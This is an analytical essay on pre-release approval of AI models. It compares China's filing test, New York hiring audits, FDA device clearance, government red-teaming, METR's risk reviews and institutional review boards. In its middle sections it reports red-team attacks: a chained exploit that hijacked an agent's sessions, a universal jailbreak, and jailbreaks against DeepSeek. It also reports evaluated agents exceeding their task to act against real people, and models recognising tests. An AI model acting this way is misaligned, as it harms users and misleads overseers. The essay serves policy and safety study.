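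The two economists find that giving the reviewer more power is only sometimes better. If tests cost nothing and delay does no harm, a reviewer who sets the bar in advance makes no mistakes. Once tests are expensive enough, society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop testing and apply, and limiting the reviewer to a single yes or no. A powerful reviewer ignores both the cost of the tests and what the company gains from a release.

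### What the reviewer can see

Carpenter and Ting assume that the regulator sees every experiment. Henry and Ottaviani assume that all results are public, though they note that the outcome would be the same if the company saw the results first and could prove them, as long as the reviewer knew how long the research had lasted. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers cannot tell whether a company has searched for hazards at all. These different assumptions largely explain the opposite results. A company with too little evidence gains nothing by staying silent if a reviewer can see how much testing it has done, but it can safely avoid searching if nobody can see that.

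Drug trials mostly fit the assumption that tests are visible. Companies need permission to test a new drug on people, and hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians take part in the trials. But Carpenter and Ezell note that a drug company can see parts of its trial records that the regulator cannot. They list several ways a reviewer of AI models could be worse informed. A reviewer might see a laboratory but not all of its tests, or the original model but not a modified version. Even a reviewer who saw every test could miss a danger that the tests did not detect.

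An AI company can do open-ended red teaming with a few employees on its own computers, so outsiders may not know whether it has done any. They can more easily tell whether it ran the required tests, because the reviewer asks for each result by name. An approval regime could therefore lead the same company to do more required testing, as Carpenter and Ting predict, and less open-ended red teaming, as Polinsky and Shavell's model suggests.

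The models that support a veto also include only one kind of test. The company chooses how much to test but not what to test for, so the reviewer always learns more from extra testing about the only thing that matters in the model. Gan's model of an AI company's computing power similarly treats safety research as a single activity. These models cannot show whether requiring more tests would crowd out the search for other hazards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can, but it has no veto and no company that would otherwise release an untested product. The case for a veto is strong for a developer that runs hardly any tests, because there is little open-ended search to lose, but the risk of displacement deserves more weight for one that already searches widely.

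Henry and Ottaviani's remark about the length of the research suggests that a reviewer might not need to see every result of an open search as it arrives. Reliable evidence of how much a company searched would by itself remove some of the advantage of not looking. Outside evaluators with employee-level access could provide that evidence. But a company can meet a target for hours of red teaming without finding anything, for example by giving the work to inexperienced staff.

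### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) define safety work as workplace activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments. They define the safety of work as the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mostly a performance, in that people do it partly to show others, and themselves, that they take safety seriously. It may also prevent injuries, but that is only one of its purposes.

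*Smoke screen safety*, a critical blog post, lists the four kinds of safety work that Rae and Provan distinguish. Social safety work affirms that an organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets rules and follows them, and physical safety work changes the workplace. In an AI company, examples might be a speech by the chief executive, a report for a regulator, a form that staff must fill in before each evaluation, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Of these, only the filter changes how the model responds to users. The post objects that safety is about helping people deal with risk, and is not any of these four things. That is a reasonable warning that the list may be incomplete, but the categories are still useful for sorting what a reviewer asks for.

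*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) suggests how other work can displace the search for hazards. The safety professionals it studied concentrated on administrative and social work and on demonstrating safety. They found it difficult to change physical conditions within their organisations, and managers put other goals ahead of their advice. They often could not state an objective for their own tasks. Many members of AI safety teams, by contrast, are researchers who build safeguards themselves. But a researcher who spends most of the year on reports for reviewers has a job closer to the one described in the study.

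Comcare, an Australian workplace regulator, also raised this problem in a session with Rae and Provan, *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*. The session asked inspectors what evidence they rely on when they regulate management systems in the hope of changing frontline work. Reviewers of AI models could ask the same question about risk reports.

### Tests that cannot reveal danger

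Safety work can also do harm by making people overconfident. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe activities that assure people of safety even when that assurance is unwarranted. They call this probative blindness, from the legal term "probative", which describes evidence that helps to prove something. They find it in past accidents and in everyday safety work. Even a diligent team can run a test honestly and learn nothing from it.

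Passing a test can be weak evidence that a model is safe. In an invented example, a reviewer thinks a model is 80 percent likely to be safe, and every safe model passes the test. If half of all dangerous models fail, a pass should raise the reviewer's confidence to 89 percent. If only 5 percent of dangerous models fail, a pass should raise it to 81 percent. If no dangerous models fail, confidence should stay at 80 percent, no matter how much the test cost or how well the company documented it. A reviewer who becomes more confident anyway has been misled, which can happen when a model behaves well only because it recognises the test.

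Laws can also fail when the terms they use don't fully capture the danger they stand for. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the legal research group LawAI, gives the example of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union developed a system that sent missiles into space and brought them down before they completed an orbit, which complied with the treaty but kept the threat it was meant to remove. The article also defends imperfect rules, because a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive dangerously at 50. A listed test can likewise be worth requiring if it catches most of the danger and everyone understands what it involves.

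Five questions, based on this research, help to separate proxy compliance from useful compliance:

1. Before the work starts, can anyone say what result would delay or change the release?
2. Would a dangerous model get a different result from a safe one, and has anyone checked by testing a model with a known flaw?
3. Have earlier results led anyone to change a model, its safeguards or a release plan?
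4. Can the people doing the work say which danger it is meant to reduce?
5. What would they do with the time if the reviewer stopped asking for the work?

No single answer is decisive, because a test that has never changed anything may still discourage staff from weakening a safeguard, as Anthropic's safeguards report did. A bad answer to the second question is the hardest to explain away, and the quick tests of biological knowledge that Anthropic's models now pass do badly on that question. The first question is harder to answer for open-ended red teaming, since nobody can describe an unknown hazard in advance, but managers can still decide beforehand how serious a discovery would have to be to stop the release.

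## What required reviews of AI systems have found and missed

China requires official clearance before release for public chatbots, and the United States requires it for AI medical devices. New York City requires an audit of hiring software but lets employers use the software whatever the auditor finds. Government testers in the United States and Britain, and METR, examine frontier models with the developers' permission. Nobody has recorded what developers' staff would have done without these reviews, so the cases are better evidence of which hazards a review finds than of how much other safety work it displaces.

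### China's filing test

In China, before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion, it must assess the service's safety and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials also test the service themselves, and a company that fails cannot launch. The technical document TC260-003 set the standard for the assessment in March 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it on 1 November 2025.

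The company builds most of the test itself. The national standard, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), sets the minimum sizes and pass marks.

| What the company builds | Minimum size | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 answers checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers contain none of the listed risks |
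| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at most 5 percent |
| Keywords for filtering | 10,000 | None | None |

The company must update the keywords every week and the questions every month. It must also check its training data, and it can't use any source in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy".

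The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the national image, though this group also covers terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright and privacy breaches, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups but only 20 for each of the others, and its keyword list has to cover only those 17.

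None of the 31 entries mentions hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control, which every signatory to the European code must assess. An entry for other illegal content could cover some requests for help with these. The standard also requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that an attacker can trigger, and to watch for malicious inputs. But the question banks test only a model's written answers, so a company could pass without learning whether its model can break into a computer network.

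The bank of questions that a model should answer is a sensible precaution. It covers subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political, as it could if reviewers tested only for refusals.

The main pass mark is less sensible, because it averages over all the risks. If a company writes the minimum of 50 questions about one risk in a bank of 2,000, and its model answers them all unsafely, the model could still score above 97 percent, because those questions are only 2.5 percent of the bank. The refusal test might not catch the problem either, since the minimum of 20 questions on a risk is only 4 percent of a bank of 500.

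The standard also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This is good practice if the final test uses different questions, but the instructions for building the banks don't require that. A company that reuses the same questions in the final test will learn little about how the model handles other questions. The monthly updates help only if the new questions differ a lot from the old ones.

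Companies can't predict everything they will be asked, because officials ask questions of their own. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024), published before the national standard existed, describes one such case. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that officials came to its office to test its model. The model failed the first time without a clear explanation, so the company asked its peers what might have gone wrong and adjusted the model partly by guesswork. It passed on the second attempt, and the process took months. The veto made the company do more work on its model, but staff who don't know why a model failed may spend much of that time finding out what the reviewer wants.

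CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025, provides some evidence on the dangers that the filing test leaves out. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, helped draft the national standard. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, its most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it ran a downloaded copy of the model without the filters that a filed service would have, so the filed service may have been harder to misuse. Still, the result shows that a developer can know the Chinese standard very well and release a model with weak defences of its own.

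CSET's editor finds it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people applying for jobs or promotion. An employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor to test it for bias every year, post the results online and tell applicants about the software. The law sets no pass mark, so the auditor cannot block the software's use.

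The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination, though it isn't proof.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to look for these audits as a job applicant would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers then checked the students' findings, wrote to the employers, and confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

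The employers for which researchers found no audit may not have broken the law. It applies only if software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties because one gives its score more weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer was required to have one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". The sample also came mainly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

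The published audits may understate how many tools have impact ratios below 0.8. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below that level, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, if not most, fell below it. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, and Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

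Employers have a financial reason to hide bad results. The city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit gives plaintiffs evidence. Polinsky and Shavell described a similar problem, in which a duty to disclose makes bad results more costly. Under the city's law, some employers checked for bias but kept the results to themselves. Others may have avoided checking by deciding that the law didn't cover them.

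The audits can also miss bias because of how the law defines it. Auditors check race and sex but not age. The first federal case on bias in hiring software, settled in 2023, concerned a system that automatically rejected older applicants. City rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. Auditors left out 20 percent of the ratios for that reason, many of them for indigenous people. Ratios based on so few applicants would have been unreliable, but leaving them out means the audits give the least information about some of the smallest groups.

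New York City did little to find employers that ignored Local Law 144. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied on complaints and received two in two years. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, staff sent only three to the right place. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

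Local Law 144 is weak evidence about approval regimes, because a reviewer with a veto would at least know which products had been submitted for review. But the same question of scope would arise under an approval regime for AI whenever a developer had to decide whether an update counted as a new model. If nobody checks those decisions, some models that need a review will not get one.

### AI medical devices

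The FDA has authorised AI medical devices for decades, and companies can't sell them without this authorisation. Most of these devices read scans or other measurements. Most go through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA usually doesn't require a trial on patients for this.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which a test on patients might reveal. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalled devices often had no reported clinical validation, meaning no test of how well they worked on patients or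 patient data.

A recall is an imperfect sign of a false approval. It can be a software correction made while the device stays in use, and a device without recalls may have faults that nobody has noticed. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls. Carpenter and Ting's model predicts more early false approvals for large companies, but large companies also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to handle them. The study also does not prove that clinical validation would have prevented the recalls, since devices with and without it may differ in other ways.

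The public often can't tell what evidence the FDA relied on. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) examined the public summaries for 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Nearly half of the summaries left out the study design, and about 95 percent gave no patient demographics. Only six devices had reported results from a randomised trial. The FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, so these figures cover only what was made public.

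In this case the veto did not lead companies to run the most informative test, because the reviewer didn't ask for it. Carpenter and Ting's model predicts this. The 510(k) route saves companies much work, and most of the devices have not been recalled. But a company that has shown its device to be equivalent to an older one may still not know how well the new one works on patients.

### What government testers found in 2025

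The best evidence that outside review can find hazards comes from voluntary tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Both companies published accounts of the tests in September 2025.

CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on websites for its users. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that its staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. CAISI's testers got past those protections by combining the flaws with a trick that misled the AI model. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

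No list of required tests would have included this attack, because it depended on details of one product and on a combination that the product's makers had dismissed. Finding it took people who understood both ordinary computer security and AI models. CAISI had early access to the agent but found the flaws in the released version, so a review that ended on the release date would have missed them.

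AISI worked on a different danger, the misuse of models to make biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers material that ordinary attackers don't have, including prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI fixed weaknesses between rounds of attacks by AISI.

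Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI repeated access to the classifiers that guard its models. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of attack that got through, including a universal jailbreak. Anthropic responded to the jailbreak by redesigning part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method. The redesign took more work than a patch, but it would have been worth doing whoever had found the problem.

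Both accounts come from the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to publish and had an interest in appearing cooperative. The companies don't say how many hours their staff spent supporting the testers or how many attempts found nothing. Still, the flaws were real enough for the companies to change their products. The testers had no veto, so reporting a flaw did not automatically delay anything.

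Open-ended searches for hazards can also miss them. Long testing of Fable 5 before its release, for example, did not prevent the dispute over a narrower jailbreak.

Testing can also create hazards. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to copy the conditions of a real attacker. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations, tightened its controls and announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Because the tests were voluntary, developers did not have to wait for them. If releases had depended on the tests, the government would have had to delay models for weeks or allow their release without the most realistic tests.

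### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews dealt with a harder question than whether an attack works. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, assessed that argument for METR.

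The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

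The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's staff or data, so they could find gaps in the argument but could hardly discover a hazard that the staff had not written down. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

This review shows how little a yes-or-no decision can convey. A reviewer with a veto would have approved the models if judging only whether the risk was low, but blocked them if judging whether the evidence was good enough. Anthropic's safety team would then have had to produce better evidence, and it is not clear that they could have done so quickly. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine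 human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. A demand for adequate evidence could therefore lead to valuable research or to months spent writing longer reports.

METR's other reviews had similar outcomes. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. The review relied partly on the fact that people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

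Reviews before a release have relied heavily on what the developer supplies. For Mythos 5, released in June, METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for METR to set one. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR had access to the model for ten business days but based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the published summary before METR signed off on it. As models become too capable for the reviewer's own tests, the developer's staff must produce more of the evidence, and the reviewer has less of its own to compare it with.

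More access changed what METR could conclude in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but it thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. This disagreement is important because Karnofsky had said that the pressure to find nothing was strongest in judgements about thresholds. Outsiders can't fully check METR's view. In a related assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help competitors.

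Models also increasingly recognise that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. When a model suspects a test, passing it is much weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

### Fixed lists and free searches

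The reviews differ in how far the reviewer followed a list and how well the developer could predict the test.

| Review | Power over release | List or free search | Could the developer predict the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Veto | List of 31 risks, plus officials' own questions | The topics and pass marks, but not every question |
| FDA authorisation of AI devices | Veto | Evidence that the device matches an older one | Largely |
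| Local Law 144 | None | One statistic, for race and sex | Yes |
| CAISI and AISI tests in 2025 | None | Mostly free search for ways past security and safeguards | The general aim, but not the attacks |
| METR's October review | None | Free criticism of the company's own argument | Partly, since Anthropic wrote the argument |

Specialists who had inside access and could search freely made the clearest discoveries of new hazards, while fixed tests mostly produced evidence about dangers already identified. This fits the theory that reviewers with a list focus on what is on it, but the comparison is less clear-cut than it appears in the table.

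The reviewers who could search freely, however, had unusually good conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic had invited them and had engineers ready to fix what they found. It was also easy to tell whether an attack had got past the safeguards. METR's reviewers were free to criticise whatever they liked, but they could not determine whether a model had hidden aims.

Mandatory reviews can also prevent harm without leaving a public record. A company in Hangzhou changed its model after failing its review, and this became known outside the company only because an employee talked to a journalist. Makers of medical devices may likewise drop a poor product before they apply. Fixed lists also apply to companies that would never volunteer for outside testing.

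None of these reviews combined a well-documented, open-ended search for flaws with the power to block a release. CAISI and AISI depended on early access, models without safeguards, and frank conversations with the companies' engineers. OpenAI and Anthropic provided all of this when a finding led to a repair and some favourable publicity. If the same finding could have delayed a launch by a month, they would have had more reason to give the testers only what the law required.

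## What institutional review boards show

CAISI and AISI found flaws in AI models but had no power to stop a release. Institutional review boards (IRBs) are committees that must approve research on people in the United States before it starts, and they have had this power for half a century. Critics say IRBs take up experts' time with paperwork that protects nobody, and opponents of AI approval predict the same problem. Researchers have often measured how long IRBs delay studies, but have rarely measured how well they protect participants.

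### How a study gets approved

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recording how untreated syphilis progressed in 399 African American men at Tuskegee, Alabama, with 201 others for comparison. Researchers misled the men about the study. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers withheld it until the Associated Press exposed them in 1972. Two years later the National Research Act required institutions applying for federal health research grants to set up institutional review boards (IRBs). The FDA later required the same review for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever paid for them. The doctors at Tuskegee knew what syphilis does, so Congress was reacting to researchers who had ignored a known harm rather than to an undiscovered hazard.

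A hospital doctor who wants to test an experimental asthma drug on 200 patients sends an institutional review board (IRB) a detailed study plan, called a protocol, and the consent form that patients will sign. According to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, a board has at least five members. For a study this risky, a majority must meet, including at least one member who is not a scientist. They decide whether the plan minimizes risks, chooses patients fairly and gives them enough information to decide whether to take part. *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007), by the law professor Hyman, explains that boards must also judge whether the risks are reasonable given the expected benefits.

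The board can approve the plan, refuse it, or ask the doctor to revise the documents and resubmit them. After approval the doctor can enrol patients, but must report unexpected problems and get permission before changing the plan. The board reviews the study again at least once a year until it ends. A study with minimal risk can get an expedited review by one experienced member, and some kinds of study, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt.

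Even a tiny study can stall under institutional review. *My IRB Nightmare* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's comic account of trying to record how often a questionnaire for bipolar disorder agreed with doctors' later diagnoses. His hospital already used the questionnaire, so the study would have changed nothing for patients. He had to take a training course and then find a senior doctor to sign on as principal investigator, and one after another refused. He eventually gave up the study.

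### What review costs researchers

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green et al., 2006) gives the most detailed count of the work needed to get one study approved at many sites, in this case 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The study only observed ordinary care, and every site received the same plan. One site exempted the study from review, most gave it a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took a median of 286 days and ranged from 52 to 798. About three quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, usually to change the wording of the consent form. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on approvals alone, or 109 hours per site.

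When one reviewer exempts a plan and another forbids it, at least one of them has made a mistake. Relias Media's *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* describes a similar case, a study of whether doctors followed a national guideline on high blood pressure. Fourteen sites approved the study, but another board refused because the risk to patients was "too great to justify their involvement", though the guideline had been in use for years. Boards can also waste effort when they agree. In *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, 13 of 14 hospitals did their own review of a standard protocol, and none asked for a revision.

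Individual studies like these may get published because they went badly. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, therefore gathered all the data they could find, from 52 studies. They counted a cost as a burden only if it added nothing to the protection of participants. They concluded that the burden is real, but the evidence was too limited to estimate its size or to base reforms on. They made one exception for multi-site studies, where several local reviews of the same plan are likely to be wasteful. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American IRBs in the same year and found wide variation between boards and little research on how well boards protect people.

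A recent report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, cites the same 52 studies to support a much broader reform. It adds interviews with researchers, most of whom would criticise their own board only anonymously. The worst case was a study of a rare disease that used only stored samples. The university made the researchers apply through an official "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft. Approval took two and a half years. IFP later described the study to an independent board, which does reviews for a fee. The board said it would almost certainly have exempted the study in about seven days, for $1,105.

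IFP's figures on review times are weaker than this account suggests. They compare review times at one veterans' hospital from 2009 to 2011 with an independent board's published times, and the two may have reviewed different mixes of studies. Better figures would be easy to collect. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* reports every quarter how many days applications spend with the board and how many with the researcher, which shows who is slow.

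Some of the burden does not show up in review times because researchers change their behaviour. One surgeon, quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined a study that needed slivers of normal skin, 3 millimetres wide, from patients already having an operation. The consent form for the operation was one page long, but the form for the skin sample was six pages, and the surgeon had to read all of it aloud. Three patients in a row offered to sign but refused to listen. The surgeon quit after one day and never again did research that needed new patients.

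Review can also discourage researchers from improving their studies. In *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, a British survey from 2023, respondents mentioned delays 300 times and lower research quality 30 times. One explained that changing a sentence on a leaflet needs a formal amendment, so researchers "don't bother changing things" that would improve the study. People with complaints are more likely to answer such a survey, but the incentive is easy to understand. An AI safety team that needed a reviewer's permission to change a safeguard would have the same incentive to leave a mediocre one unchanged.

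### Whether review protects anyone

GAO reported in 2023 that neither of the two federal agencies in charge of IRBs, the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), had assessed how well the boards protect people. OHRP oversees research funded by the health department. Official bodies had been recommending such an assessment since 1998. The agencies had no accepted measure, and a board's contribution is hard to isolate because sponsors, hospitals and researchers also protect people.

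The agencies do check whether boards follow the rules. The FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and OHRP about seven, for some 2,300 boards. The most common problems in the FDA's formal warnings were poor meeting minutes and missing written procedures, but good records don't show that a board made good decisions. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* adds that the agencies largely rely on boards to report their own violations.

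Academic research on ethics review has a similar gap. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015), Nicholls and colleagues classified 198 papers on ethics review. Three quarters assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants. In *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection* (2019), Fernandez Lynch and colleagues argued that the field should find out whether IRBs protect participants, instead of measuring only their efficiency and compliance. Some of them had helped found a consortium for this purpose in 2018.

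Defenders of IRBs sometimes point out that few volunteers come to serious harm. This can't show that review works. Suppose that without review a share *b* of *N* studies would seriously injure someone, that review prevents a share *e* of these cases, and that a share *r* of the remaining ones become known. The number on record is then:

*N* × *b* × (1 − *e*) × *r*

If 10,000 studies produce five recorded cases of harm, review may have prevented five others, or none. It may also have prevented ten, with another five going unrecorded. A low count of recorded harms therefore can't show that review works or, as critics sometimes forget, that it is useless.

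*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 review board panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form, the easiest part of the application to correct, in 88 percent of cases. In 21 percent of the reviews of riskier studies, they did not discuss how to reduce the risk, and in half of all reviews they did not compare risks with benefits. Some members may have considered these questions silently, or seen that the plan already dealt with them.

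GAO tested boards more directly in an undercover investigation that it reported in 2009. It sent three independent boards a plan to test a medical device that did not exist, so the right answer was known in advance. One board approved the plan, and later closed. Three boards are too few to estimate how often boards approve such plans.

GAO now counts its recommendation to look for measures of effectiveness as implemented. According to GAO's update, the agencies consulted experts in 2023 and 2024, but the health department adopted no new measure. The department told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections.

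### A death in an approved study

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old technician at the asthma centre of Johns Hopkins University. In 2001 she volunteered for a study there of how healthy lungs keep their airways open. The researchers had volunteers inhale hexamethonium, a chemical that blocks certain nerve signals. Doctors had once prescribed it for high blood pressure, but the FDA had withdrawn its approval in the 1970s and had never approved it for inhaling. The evidence that people could inhale it safely came from a few small studies with about twenty subjects in total.

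The university's IRB approved the plan. Neither the researchers nor the board found articles from the 1950s that linked hexamethonium to lung damage. At the time, the main electronic index of medical papers went back only to 1966, so searching it would have missed them.

The first volunteer developed a cough and shortness of breath, which cleared up. The researchers continued the study without reporting these symptoms to the board. The second volunteer had no symptoms. Roche, the third, inhaled the drug on 4 May and soon developed a cough. Her lungs then failed, and she died on 2 June.

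In July OHRP suspended almost all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days. It found that the board had approved the study without enough information about the drug, and that it did not discuss most of its studies individually at meetings.

The board could have vetoed the study but approved it on incomplete evidence. Finding the hazard would have required a search through old journals, which neither the board nor the researchers made. There is no evidence that compliance work took time away from such a search. The first volunteer's cough was probably the best warning anyone got, and it came after approval, when the board depended on the researchers to tell it what was happening. A reviewer who only reads an AI developer's risk report before release would likewise depend on the developer to learn about problems that appear later.

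### A halt to a programme against infections

The second case concerned deadly infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors place in a large vein to give drugs to very sick patients. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube. From 2004, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins worked with more than a hundred intensive care units in Michigan to make five precautions routine. Staff washed their hands, cleaned the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, covered the patient with sterile drapes, avoided the vein in the groin and removed catheters that were no longer needed. The units reported their infection rates every month. After a year and a half, the average rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use.

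The Johns Hopkins IRB had decided that the project, as an attempt to improve care, did not need its review. After a complaint, OHRP ruled in November 2007 that the project was research on human subjects, because the team was collecting data to learn something that others could use. The project therefore needed a board's approval, and the patients and staff had to give consent unless the board waived it. The precautions were ordinary good practice, and any hospital could adopt them without approval.

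Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data in Michigan, and plans to extend the programme to New Jersey and Rhode Island stalled. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande attacked the decision in the *New York Times* at the end of December. In February 2008 OHRP said the work could continue and that a board could probably have approved it through expedited review without requiring consent.

Nobody has measured how many infections the halt caused, if any. Hospitals could keep using the precautions, but they lost the monthly figures, which had helped the programme work by letting each unit see how it was doing. Other states also had to wait for a programme with unusually good results.

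OHRP had some reason to read the rule as it did, because some projects labeled quality improvement do expose patients to new risks. But the legal test was whether the team was producing generalizable knowledge, which is a poor measure of danger. A rule for AI could have the same flaw if it required a new review for every change to a model's safeguards. It would then delay a stronger filter for dangerous requests as much as it delayed a more dangerous model.

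### Arguments for and against reviewing first

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that the review board system's design leads to bad decisions even when board members are able. Boards apply vague principles, don't have to follow their own earlier decisions and rarely face an appeal, so nothing corrects their errors. They also regulate a great deal of research that was never dangerous, including interviews and surveys. Schneider thinks nobody has shown a benefit that would justify delaying useful medicine. The Academic Freedom Alliance similarly complains in *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026) that boards have drifted from judging risks to supervising the content of research.

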